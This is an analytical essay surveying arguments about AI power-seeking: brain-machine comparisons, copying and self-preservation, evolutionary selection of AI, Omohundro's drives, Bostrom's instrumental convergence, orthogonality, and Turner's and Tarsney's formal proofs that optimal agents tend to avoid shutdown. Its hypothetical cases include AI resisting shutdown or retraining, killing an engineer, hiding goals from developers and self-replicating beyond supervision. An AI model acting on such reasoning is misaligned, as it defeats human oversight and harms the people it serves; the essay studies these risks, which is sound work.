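Machines don't have the advantage in every respect. People often compare parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, with synapses, and by that measure the brain is between 100 and 10,000 times larger. It also uses far less energy. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years, and a training run that draws just one megawatt uses the same amount in three and a half hours. This comparison somewhat understates the machine's efficiency, because developers can run thousands of copies of the trained model without training it again. But AI clearly still has limits, including energy.

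The biggest difference is in how brains and digital systems share what they have learned. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, calls a computation "mortal" if it depends on the quirks of one particular piece of hardware, because what it has learned dies with that hardware. A younger machine can learn to imitate an older one, but this is slow, like education. Thousands of identical digital agents can each study different data and then average what they have learned. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections would exchange about a trillion bits each time they share. Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of what another agent saw and did isn't always enough for an agent to learn to make good decisions itself.

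Limited communication may have benefits. Genewein and colleagues describe Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep models of the world and of each other because they can take in and give out so little information. A machine that can exchange much more information might never need such models, or might form very different ones. Training on human data seems to give machines some of our abstractions anyway, though Genewein and colleagues aren't sure it gives them enough.

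These limits depend on how a system is designed and where it operates rather than on whether it is made of silicon or neurons. Genewein and colleagues note that analog computing could in principle use less energy than digital computing. If engineers saved energy by making each chip rely on its own analog quirks, they might build a silicon machine that nobody could copy. Griffiths gives the example of a space probe that has to explore by itself with little power and a slow link to Earth. It would face many of the same limits as a person, and he expects it to have similar characteristics.

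### Transistors and neurons

The best-known numerical comparison, between the speeds of neurons and transistors, appears in *The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, an essay on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A neuron can fire at most about 1,000 times a second, because after each firing it needs about a millisecond to move millions of potassium ions through its membrane. A transistor can operate at 800 GHz, or 800 billion times a second, which is 800 million times as fast. The essay suggests that someone who had seen brains but never computers might wrongly conclude that any small computing element must need a rest like the neuron's.

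The 800-million-fold ratio between transistor and neuron speeds is a bad estimate of how much faster an AI would think, and it shows how badly one can go wrong by generalising from neurons. The 800 GHz figure is for a single transistor, and whole processors run at a few gigahertz at most. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives about 1 GHz for a state-of-the-art graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI. Using that speed reduces the ratio to about one million.

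Even that ratio is too generous, because a single clock tick doesn't correspond to any useful piece of computation. On the A100, a widely used AI chip, each read or write to a small, fast memory cache takes about 30 ticks. Counting those operations instead of ticks lowers the ratio to roughly 30,000. This still compares only single components, while a thought takes many components and a long series of steps, and a brain makes up for slow neurons by running huge numbers of them at once.

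A language model can respond more slowly than a person even when its chips run about a million times as fast as neurons. According to *Ultra Instinct* (2025), a language model took about half a second to begin its answer, so it could react once or twice a second. People in conversation react five to ten times a second.

On other tasks machines are much faster. Genewein and colleagues note that language models can read several books in seconds, and that in 2026 AI translated a program of about 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. Nobody could have predicted any of these results from the speed of a transistor. We also can't learn much about an AI's goals from its speed. An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as we do can do more planning before we can respond, but we still need to know what goals it is pursuing.

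### Copies and self-preservation

Copying has a more direct effect on goals. Bostrom points out that software has less reason to protect any one copy of itself. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's goal is achieved if this copy keeps running, and *q* the chance if someone deletes it. The copy's instrumental reason to protect itself depends on *p* − *q*. For a novelist halfway through a book that nobody else could finish, *q* is close to zero, so the novelist has a strong reason to stay alive. For a program with a recent backup and a thousand identical copies working towards the same goal, *q* is almost as large as *p*, so each copy has little instrumental reason to protect itself.

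The reason returns if something threatens all the copies at once. If a company deleted a model along with its backups, or retrained every copy to want something else, *q* would be much smaller, and an AI with the original goal would have about as much reason to resist as the novelist has to avoid being run over. Copies also can't replace one another if they want different things, such as when each cares only about its own client.

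It is hard to say what an AI's "self" would be, because people can clone AI systems or split them into diverging versions. Shiller (2026) faces this problem in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* when he tries to predict how many digital minds there will be. One model on one cluster of chips might provide conversation for a hundred virtual friends. Bostrom imagines agents that swap memories and download skills, so that a population of them is more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate people. He suggests that it might be better to distinguish such agents by their final values than by their bodies or memories.

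Different constraints can change which instrumental goals an agent has without removing them all. An AI that can copy itself has less reason to protect one machine and more reason to make backups and acquire hardware to run them on. Genewein and colleagues describe a scenario of Marcus Hutter's in which digital minds live in a simulated world. Dying does them almost no harm, because a perfect backup can replace whatever is lost. They still want more and more computing resources from the physical world, to support more minds and richer simulations.

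### The charge of handwaving

Critics often dismiss the brain analogy as handwaving, on the grounds that brains and chips work under different limits. Written out, their argument is something like this:

1. Limits on time, computation and communication shaped human minds.
2. A superintelligence would work within different limits.
3. Therefore, human minds tell us nothing about how a superintelligence would behave.

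Griffiths supports the first premise well, although most of what he derives from the limits is about abilities rather than motives. The second premise is true of current AI. But the conclusion follows only if we also assume that every human trait depends on those limits.

That premise is false, and Griffiths doesn't believe it. He said on the Mindscape podcast that principles like logic and Bayesian inference should apply to humans, machines and "aliens that we haven't met yet", because they describe ideal solutions to problems that any intelligent being faces. Even *The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways* acknowledges in a footnote that a bird can teach you something about aerodynamics. We have to examine each trait separately to find out whether it carries over from brains to AI.

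| Human trait | Does it depend on the limits? | What to expect of a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from few examples | Yes, on limited time | It may have the ability but needn't |
| Exaggerating rare dangers | Yes, on limited computation | Less of it, if it can consider more outcomes |
| Protecting one's own body | Partly, since people have no backup | Little concern for one copy, more for the last |
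| Revising beliefs to fit evidence | No | The same principles should apply |
| Gathering resources | No, though limits affect which ones are useful | Likely, if it has goals that resources would serve |
| Envying rivals | Not in any obvious way | The limits don't settle it |

Envy probably comes more from evolution than from any of Griffiths's limits. A critic who thinks an AI wouldn't feel it, or act as though it did, needs an argument about evolution and can't rely on the difference between brains and chips.

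The objection is much stronger as a demand for an explanation. Anyone who expects an AI to share a human trait should be able to name a cause of that trait that would also operate in the AI, which is Bartha's test. The brain's lack of a backup is a critical difference when predicting whether an AI would risk losing one machine, but it is irrelevant to whether the AI would learn from evidence. Many brain analogies fail the test because the people making them never mention a cause.

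Reassuring analogies to humans often have the same weakness. The optimist in Byrnes's dialogue relied on human kindness, and people sometimes argue that a superintelligence would leave us alone because most people don't want to rule the world. These arguments have the same form as "intelligent people want power, so an intelligent AI would". Anyone who rejects the argument about power because AI has different limits should be equally suspicious of the reassuring ones.

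Some of what makes people fairly safe may depend on their physical limits. A tyrant has to sleep, grows old, and can do very little without thousands of other people, who may refuse to help. An AI that could run as many copies of itself as its hardware allowed would need less help and wouldn't have to die. If such an AI had human ambitions, it would be more dangerous than a human with the same ambitions.

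An AI could make the same mistake about us. Griffiths imagines a superintelligence trying to infer what people want from what they do. It would notice that we haven't cured cancer, and unless it allowed for our limited brains, it might conclude that we didn't want to.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the comparison with brains about as firmly as anyone. An essay on their website compares expecting an AI to work like a brain to expecting a robot arm to bleed when cut. They still expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it. Their argument depends on what goals training would give the AI and what the AI would then have reason to do. It doesn't require the AI to hate us or to crave power as some people do.

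## The case that the human drive for power comes from evolution

Some people crave power, and many more enjoy status or winning. If evolution built these drives into us, there is no reason to expect an AI that never evolved to start out with them. This claim is about the history of brains, so it is separate from the one about hardware. A perfect copy of an ambitious politician's brain, running on chips, would presumably be ambitious too. A machine that engineers grew from living neurons, but without the circuits behind our innate drives, might have no ambition at all.

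### Intelligence without the instincts

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article for Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that the human drive for power comes from evolution. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, so intelligence doesn't determine what the goal is. Evolution wired the goals of survival and reproduction into even the simplest nervous systems, and intelligence evolved later because it served them. Among our primate ancestors, it also helped individuals dominate others and so have more offspring. Zador and LeCun think this history is why people confuse intelligence with a drive for power. An AI hasn't been through natural selection, so they argue that its designers can give it intelligence without the instincts evolution gave us.

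Zador and LeCun use other intelligent animals to argue that seeking dominance is more closely linked to testosterone than to intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females don't seek dominance.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He thinks people confuse intelligence with motivation when they reason that a more intelligent AI would domesticate or exterminate us because we did the same to less intelligent animals. Natural selection is competitive, so in our species reasoning comes together with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources, but those goals belong to a circuit in one primate's brain. He criticizes AI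 horror stories for projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In an essay for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes Pinker's remark that women are already an example of an advanced intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer.

Boudry adds in a footnote that women still have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone tamper with their life goals. Wanting to survive is different from wanting to dominate. The drive to dominate varies among intelligent animals, even between the sexes of one species, so it can't be an automatic result of intelligence. The same argument doesn't work for survival, because elephants, orangutans and women all try to stay alive, and all of them evolved. Zador and LeCun therefore have to rely on their causal explanation, which is a good explanation of the survival instinct, since worms avoid harm without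 being intelligent, but doesn't cover anything beyond that instinct.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the public argument that began when LeCun shared the article. The argument was over the reply that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI could seek power without any instinct to do so. Another reply accepts that selection produces the instinct, but adds that AI systems may undergo selection too.

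### Whether AI systems could evolve selfishness

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made this second reply in 2023, and Boudry and Simon Friederich examine it in *The Selfish Machine?*. Natural selection doesn't require DNA or even life. On the biologist Richard Lewontin's influential definition, it happens whenever a population meets three conditions:

1. Individuals differ from one another.
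2. Some kinds of individual survive and reproduce more than others.
3. Offspring tend to inherit the features that made the difference.

Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three conditions for natural selection. There are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers carry features of the successful ones into later systems. He expects companies and governments competing with their rivals to hand more and more decisions to the most effective agents, which he thinks will be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by morals. Software also copies itself far faster than animals breed, so selection could change AI very quickly.

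Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people tend to kill dogs that attack them, or at least keep those dogs from breeding. Biologists usually count animals as domesticated if humans control their reproduction, and by that standard AI is domesticated. People decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 didn't produce it by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks begins with a definition that covers breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces.

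They add, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, that some processes are more Darwinian than others. In a typical Darwinian process, parents pass small random variations to their offspring. AI developers make big, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from other companies' systems, so their systems often have no clear line of descent. Most importantly, the people who select AI systems can think ahead.

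A commenter on *AI and Evolution*, a forum post about Hendrycks's paper, separates two meanings of "selfish". A parent who cares for a child may do so entirely for the child's sake, even though the behaviour spreads the parent's genes. The same could be true of AI, since caring would spread if people preferred to keep and copy systems that care about them.

Fierce competition between companies doesn't necessarily change this. Airlines compete too, and flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and accidents are expensive. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has many more uses and its makers don't understand its inner workings. But for most of history breeders didn't understand genetics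 either, and they still produced tame animals, along with some unexpected failures such as poisonous potatoes.

The comparison with breeding is a strong answer to the claim that competition must produce selfish AI, but a weaker reason to expect safe AI. People breed some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill, so Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". Breeders are also limited to selecting for what they can observe. In a passage the paper quotes, Darwin wrote that man "can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature acts on every internal organ.

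This limitation matters more for AI than for dogs, because a dog can't work out what its breeder is looking for and fake it. Boudry and Friederich respond that an AI would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness, so the deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is true, but an AI has a reason to hide any goal its developers would reject, selfish or not. If such a goal arose in some other way, selecting for good behaviour might not remove it.

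Domestication could also end if AI systems copied themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, and the copies varied. The systems could then "go feral" and begin to evolve blindly. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous, and Boudry thinks self-replicating AI should probably be banned. But Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind selection would last, because a superintelligence could plan its own successors. If many such systems were competing, however, selection could continue, because the ones whose plans produced the most copies would still become the most common.

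### Evolution as a warning about training

Zador and LeCun say that AI won't inherit the drives evolution gave us. Pessimists also cite evolution, but they say that it failed to give us the drive it was selecting for, and that AI training will fail in the same way.

Evolution favours whatever spreads genes, though it doesn't literally aim at anything. People mostly want other things, which used to lead to children. According to Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares use food as an example in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: people crave ice cream and Doritos, although evolution favours organisms that survive and reproduce. *A lot of people want kids*, on the book's website, gives more examples. Sperm banks have to pay donors, although a man who wanted above all to spread his genes would pay to donate. Most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. Between 1950 and 2023, births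 per woman in the most industrialised regions fell from roughly three or four to two or fewer.

The essay then describes a hypothetical treatment that makes a child immune to disease by replacing all the DNA in the child's cells with different molecular machinery. It predicts that parents would eventually accept the treatment gladly, because they love their children and don't care about DNA. If AIs came to care about kindness only in the way that people care about genetic fitness, they might invent a way to get what they want without being kind, much as people use birth control to have sex without reproducing.

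Not everyone agrees that humans are a failure by evolution's standard. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* measures success by how many copies of human genes exist, and finds that we have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. The standard itself is also disputed. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that organisms could make spare copies of their DNA in every cell using almost no extra resources, yet this would make them less fit, so evolution can't simply be favouring more DNA. If it favours heritable traits, whatever molecule carries them, healthy children without DNA might count as a success.

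Yudkowsky and Soares reply that what people want has only recently diverged from reproduction, and that technology will probably widen the gap. They seem right about motives, even if the gene count accurately reflects the results so far. Their point also makes the warning more worrying, because an AI could produce excellent results for a long time while wanting something else.

### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope disputes the comparison itself in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly increase and the methods that kept it aligned stop working. People who expect it often cite human history, since humans went from stone tools to space travel very quickly by evolutionary standards, with little change to their brains.

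Pope thinks this leap had a cause that AI training lacks. An animal passes on its genes, but what it learned is lost when it dies. Suppose a brain makes two small updates a second. Over a 20-year generation, that comes to about 1.2 billion updates, while evolution takes one step. Once culture let people pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, knowledge could build up about 100,000 times faster than it had through evolution.

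Unlike evolution, AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, instead of splitting it across millions of training runs for much smaller ones. So they have no comparable store of wasted learning that an AI could suddenly start using. Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars sometimes exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps, which gives other car makers no reason to expect their own cars to explode.

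His account of the human leap may be too simple. Many young animals learn by watching their parents, so some learning passed between generations long before humans appeared, and nobody has established exactly what made human culture develop so rapidly. If we don't know the cause, we can't be sure that AI lacks it. But this uncertainty doesn't help people who use the human leap as evidence, because they also need to know what caused it.

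Pope thinks a sudden leap could happen if AIs sped up AI research, or if they gathered and refined their own training data. He considers the second riskier, because feedback between a model and its data could move the model away from human values. He argues that we should study these processes directly and not assume that they will repeat human history.

Pope also denies that we can infer anything about AI values from humans' indifference to genetic fitness. Nobody alive today grew up on the ancient savannah, and people learn throughout their lives, so he sees a modern person as more like a new system trained on new data than an old system meeting new conditions. He is answering the usual argument that evolution trained humans on the savannah and that this training failed once they had ice cream and contraception. He thinks learning within one lifetime is a better guide to AI than evolution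 is, though he says that is a very low bar.

This is a good objection to the usual account, but the underlying problem remains. A child born today learns from new experiences, but evolution settled what feels rewarding long ago. Sugar tastes good because it once signalled useful food. The brain never rewarded genetic fitness itself, only things that tended to go with it, and people learned to pursue those things. AI developers similarly reward what they can measure, such as a high user rating, hoping it goes with what they want. Unlike evolution, which couldn't change a person's rewards within their lifetime, developers can change an AI's reward, but only after they notice a problem.

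### What defenders have answered since

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, defended their book against the philosopher William MacAskill in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He agrees that engineers have many tools that evolution lacked, but thinks they won't be enough if companies race to build superintelligence. He sees evolution as only an illustration of a more general point, that the link between what a process trains for and what a much smarter mind ends up wanting is complicated and depends on details.

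Bensinger then restates the argument without mentioning evolution. Training for success tends to produce a mind with many internal drives whose balance happens to succeed during training. Today's AI systems show signs of such a mixture. Developers' repairs are also shallow, so a model that behaves well in one language may behave badly when the user switches to Portuguese. This version is better because researchers can test it on actual AI systems. It also depends much less on evolution. The human case shows that a mind can end up not wanting what its training favoured, but we have to study AI systems to find out how often this will happen with them, and how badly.

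*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* uses dogs instead of humans as the example. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts all the network's parameters to improve its score. Unlike evolution, breeders and developers choose both the environment and what counts as success. Dogs have lower levels of a stress hormone than wolves and respond strongly to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

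| | Natural selection | Dog breeding | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides success | Survival and reproduction | The breeder's wishes | Data and rewards that developers choose |
| How change arises | Chance variation in genes | Chance variation in genes | Direct adjustment of parameters |
| What gets selected | Anything that affects reproduction | Traits the breeder can notice | Outputs that people or programs can score |

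The essay argues that gradient descent should work better than breeding because it doesn't have to wait for lucky mutations. A language model can also represent ideas that no dog's genes encode, such as "what the user would want". But the essay acknowledges that understanding an idea doesn't guarantee acting on it, and that a superintelligent dog might be a mixed blessing, because it might replace us with owners who would love dogs and play with them more than we ever could. This is very close to Yudkowsky and Soares's warning, because breeding can make an animal friendly to humans as it knows them without making it want what humans want.

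### Drives an AI could acquire

The evolutionary argument is a good reason not to expect an AI to inherit a craving for dominance. An AI has no ancestors who won mates by fighting, and not all clever animals seek dominance anyway. The argument is much less informative about drives that an AI could acquire in other ways.

One way evolution could influence an AI that never evolved is through human writing. Language models learn from an enormous amount of it, much of it about ambition, rivalry and revenge. Boudry, who thinks fears of AI domination are mostly projection, concedes in Human Progress that models can lie and manipulate because people do, even when developers try to train them not to. He regards this as role-play rather than a sign of lasting motives, but still thinks it is reason enough not to give today's AI agents unrestricted access to people's email and bank accounts.

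Rewards could also give an AI a drive for power. Evolution favoured ambition in some of our ancestors because it brought them more offspring. Similarly, if a company trains an AI to win market share, and the AI does better whenever it gains control over money or people, training may strengthen a habit of gaining control. This could happen even if the AI didn't enjoy high status or resent its rivals. Whether the habit would grow into a general drive depends on how the AI applies what it has learned to new situations, which we can't learn from studying dogs or primates.

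## Why power is useful for most goals

An AI that doesn't crave power could still seek it as a way to get something else it wants. This argument applies to any agent that has a goal and is good at working out how to achieve it, whether or not the agent resembles a person.

### A robot that plays chess

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in 2008, illustrates these drives with a harmless-sounding robot whose only goal is to play chess.

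A robot whose only goal is to play chess has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, because it would then play no more chess. It also has a reason to resist anyone changing its goal to include checkers, because it would then play less chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro adds that the robot would benefit from more computing power, chess books and tutors. It could pay for them by robbing a bank. Nothing in its goal counts against robbery, or against killing an engineer who keeps trying to unplug it.

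Some of Omohundro's listeners objected that he was treating machines as people, or that his conclusions held only for evolved creatures. He replies in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that evolution does reward reproduction, but that a chess-playing robot would have reason to copy itself because the copies would play more chess. The same answer applies to Zador and LeCun's point about the survival instinct.

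Omohundro thinks the same logic applies to anything that is trying to accomplish something, including companies, insect hives and bacteria. Bacteria don't fit well because they don't plan. A bacterium swims towards food because its ancestors that did so left more descendants. The chess robot is a better example because planning is enough to give it these aims.

Omohundro also expects self-improving AI systems to become more like the ideal agent of economics, which maximises *expected utility*. Such an agent gives every possible outcome a score, called a utility, and picks the action with the highest average score, weighting each outcome by its probability. An agent that falls short of this ideal can waste its resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. An AI that could inspect its own design would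 have a reason to remove such flaws before anyone exploited them.

Bostrom is more cautious about this step. An agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and it saves some thinking. So advanced AI may never become perfectly consistent. The mathematical versions of the argument, however, usually assume an ideal planner.

### From drives to reasons

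Bostrom took up Omohundro's idea in 2012 but avoided the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that willpower can resist. His instrumental convergence thesis is instead about an agent's reasons for acting.

Like the chess robot, most agents have a reason to resist changes to their final goals, but there are exceptions. An agent that nobody would otherwise trust might make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify the change. People also sometimes choose to change what they care about. Someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it. Extra intelligence isn't always worth having either. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

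Even an agent with a modest goal could find uses for a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to count them again and again. Each count adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent will keep counting if nothing else it could do would help more. Similarly, an agent that cared about only one small region of space could use resources from elsewhere to defend it.

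Both examples assume that resources are easy to acquire. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that could build self-copying space probes would find them easy to acquire, because it would only have to launch one probe. An agent without such technology, or one whose rivals had already claimed everything within reach, might not find expansion worthwhile.

Bostrom concludes that an AI's good behaviour can depend on its circumstances. An AI whose only goal was to compute digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced the most digits. If it came to expect that destroying humanity would produce more, it would stop cooperating at once.

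### Whether intelligence brings good goals

Power-seeking would not be alarming if every superintelligence had good goals. An AI devoted to human welfare would also have reason to keep running and gather resources, and people might be glad if it did. The argument that superintelligence is dangerous therefore also relies on the orthogonality thesis.

Bostrom's main argument for the orthogonality thesis is that intelligence, as he defines it, is skill at finding means to ends, and an agent can use that skill for any end. For example, a programmer could make a chess program search for losing moves instead of winning ones by changing little more than the sign of its scoring function.

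A sufficiently intelligent agent might discover what is morally right and still not do it. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, because action also needs a desire. If he was right, an AI could learn every moral truth without changing what it wants. Even if Hume was wrong, Bostrom's thesis could still be true, because an agent's other desires might be strong enough to outweigh its moral beliefs.

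Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from a richer sense of rationality. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. We may want to call him irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, the ability that would make an AI powerful.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. People expect a superintelligence to escape human control because it would have more general intelligence than we do, meaning it would be better at nearly everything. But Müller and Cannon find the orthogonality thesis plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach whatever goals an agent already has. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. A person brought up to care only about counting grains of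 sand could decide that this was pointless and stop, and Müller and Cannon ask what would prevent a superintelligence from doing the same.

Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that being able to revise a goal doesn't give an agent a motive to revise it. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any philosopher, but if it wanted only paperclips, it would have no motive to act on their conclusions. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes what would happen if such an AI considered whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips. It would judge each goal by the number of paperclips that would result, and by that standard, switching goals is usually a mistake.

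Häggström also describes a case in which the paperclip maker would change its goal. A more powerful AI reads the paperclip maker's code and threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it can find. It offers instead to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip maker agrees to care about ecosystems rather than paperclips. The paperclip maker accepts because the deal results in more paperclips.

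People do revise their goals without being threatened, and Dung suggests two explanations. Perhaps our only final goals are basic ones such as breathing and eating, which we don't revise. Or perhaps AI is different, because in reinforcement learning the system only learns to earn a reward that developers choose. Developers can train systems to be excellent at earning almost any reward, including pointless ones. Some game-playing systems, for example, move in circles indefinitely because doing so earns points. Dung admits that nobody knows whether such a wide range of rewards could produce all the abilities of a superintelligence.

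Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an action to be right without feeling some motivation to do it. Dung points out that this is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, these philosophers would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Their view therefore offers little reassurance about how a superintelligence would act.

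These replies are good reasons to think that a superintelligence *could* have bad goals, but much weaker evidence that it would. The paperclip maker keeps its goal because Häggström assumes it has only one, whereas a real AI might have several goals, including improving its own values.

### Rewards, states and options

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed the idea of instrumental convergence mathematically. They wanted to clarify a dispute about whether people worry about power-seeking AI because they imagine that machines are like humans. They used a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of reinforcement learning.

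In this model, the world is always in one of a finite number of *states*. At each step the agent takes an action, which moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, sometimes with an element of chance. A *reward function*, R, gives each state a number, and stands for the agent's goal. The *discount rate*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards matter. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of what it would count for now. An optimal agent follows the plan with the largest expected total:

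*R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …*

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state *s* is therefore an average over the different reward functions that an agent might have:

*POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]*

Here V\*(s, γ) is the largest total reward an agent can expect if it starts from *s*. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't affect. The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

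*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes one of their examples as a choice between a room on the left, a room on the right and permanent shutdown. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent gets the same reward at every step. That reward averages 1/2, so the power of shutdown is 1/2.

The right-hand room has two states, and the agent can stay in either, so it chooses the one with the higher reward. The higher of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so a state in this room has a power of 2/3. The left-hand room also has two states, but the agent can't stay in one of them for more than one step at a time. The other state in that room has a power of about 7/12 for a very patient agent. If an agent could move in one step to any of ten states and stay there, its power would be 10/11.

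The model draws the reward for shutdown at random, just as it does for every other state, so shutdown carries no built-in penalty. Shutdown scores low because an agent that has shut down can't move to a state with a higher reward, as an agent in another low-reward state usually can.

### Reshuffling the rewards

The scores depend on which reward functions are averaged. If we consider only an agent rewarded solely for being in the shutdown state, shutdown has the most power. To get a result that doesn't depend on one choice of rewards, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states.

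For example, suppose a very patient agent must choose between shutdown and a room with two states, A and B. It can stay in either state for as long as it likes. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to shutdown, A and B in six ways.

| Reward for shutdown | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
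| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six reshufflings, and shutdown is best in the other two. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and A turns any row in which shutdown is best into one in which staying on is best, and different rows lead to different results. Staying on must therefore be best in at least as many rows as shutdown. It is also best in the two rows in which B is best, which this swap never produces, so it is best in more rows overall.

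The same reasoning works for any starting rewards. It also works in larger environments where one choice leads to a copy of everything the other leads to, plus more, as long as the agent can't reach those states in some other way.

Turner and colleagues also prove that, for most reshufflings, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward won't settle permanently in a given state if it could settle in several others. It can still pass through that state, as a robot might cross the middle of a room many times without stopping there for good. But an agent can't leave shutdown once it enters, so to settle anywhere else it has to avoid shutdown completely.

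"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" gives the example of a position in Pac-Man where a ghost will kill the player if the player goes left, leading to a "game over" state. The other directions leave thousands of long-run possibilities open, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like Pac-Man's usual scoring system.

It is not true by definition that optimal agents seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the move to the less powerful state is optimal with probability 2/3. Power is an average over goals, so a state can have a higher average even though moving there is best for fewer goals.

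The proofs are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Their results cover only agents that plan perfectly, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a later paper by Turner and Tadepalli, considers a range of less capable ones.

### A random agent

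In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney wanted a more general version that didn't assume that agents collect rewards step by step. He uses decision trees, in which some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance, and every path ends in a final outcome. A complete plan for a tree *t* gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a *lottery*. L(t) is the set of all lotteries the agent can choose from, and an agent with a larger set has more power.

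His agent maximises expected utility, but we know almost nothing about what it wants. Its utilities come from a random draw that doesn't favour any outcome over another and doesn't exclude any range of possible utilities. The probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is zero. If two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

Suppose that an agent that stays on can bring about any of three outcomes, A, B or C, while shutdown always leads to C. Suppose also that it never values two outcomes equally. Each outcome then has a 1/3 chance of being its favourite. If its favourite is A or B, it strictly prefers to stay on, so it has this preference with probability 2/3. If its favourite is C, it can get C either way, so it tosses a coin. The probability that it stays on is:

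*2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6*

With ten outcomes instead of three, the same reasoning gives a 9/10 chance that the agent strictly prefers to stay on and a 19/20 chance that it does stay on. The tendency to stay on depends partly on the coin toss. If staying on had even a tiny disadvantage, agents whose favourite was C would always choose shutdown, and the probability of staying on in the three-outcome case would fall to about 2/3.

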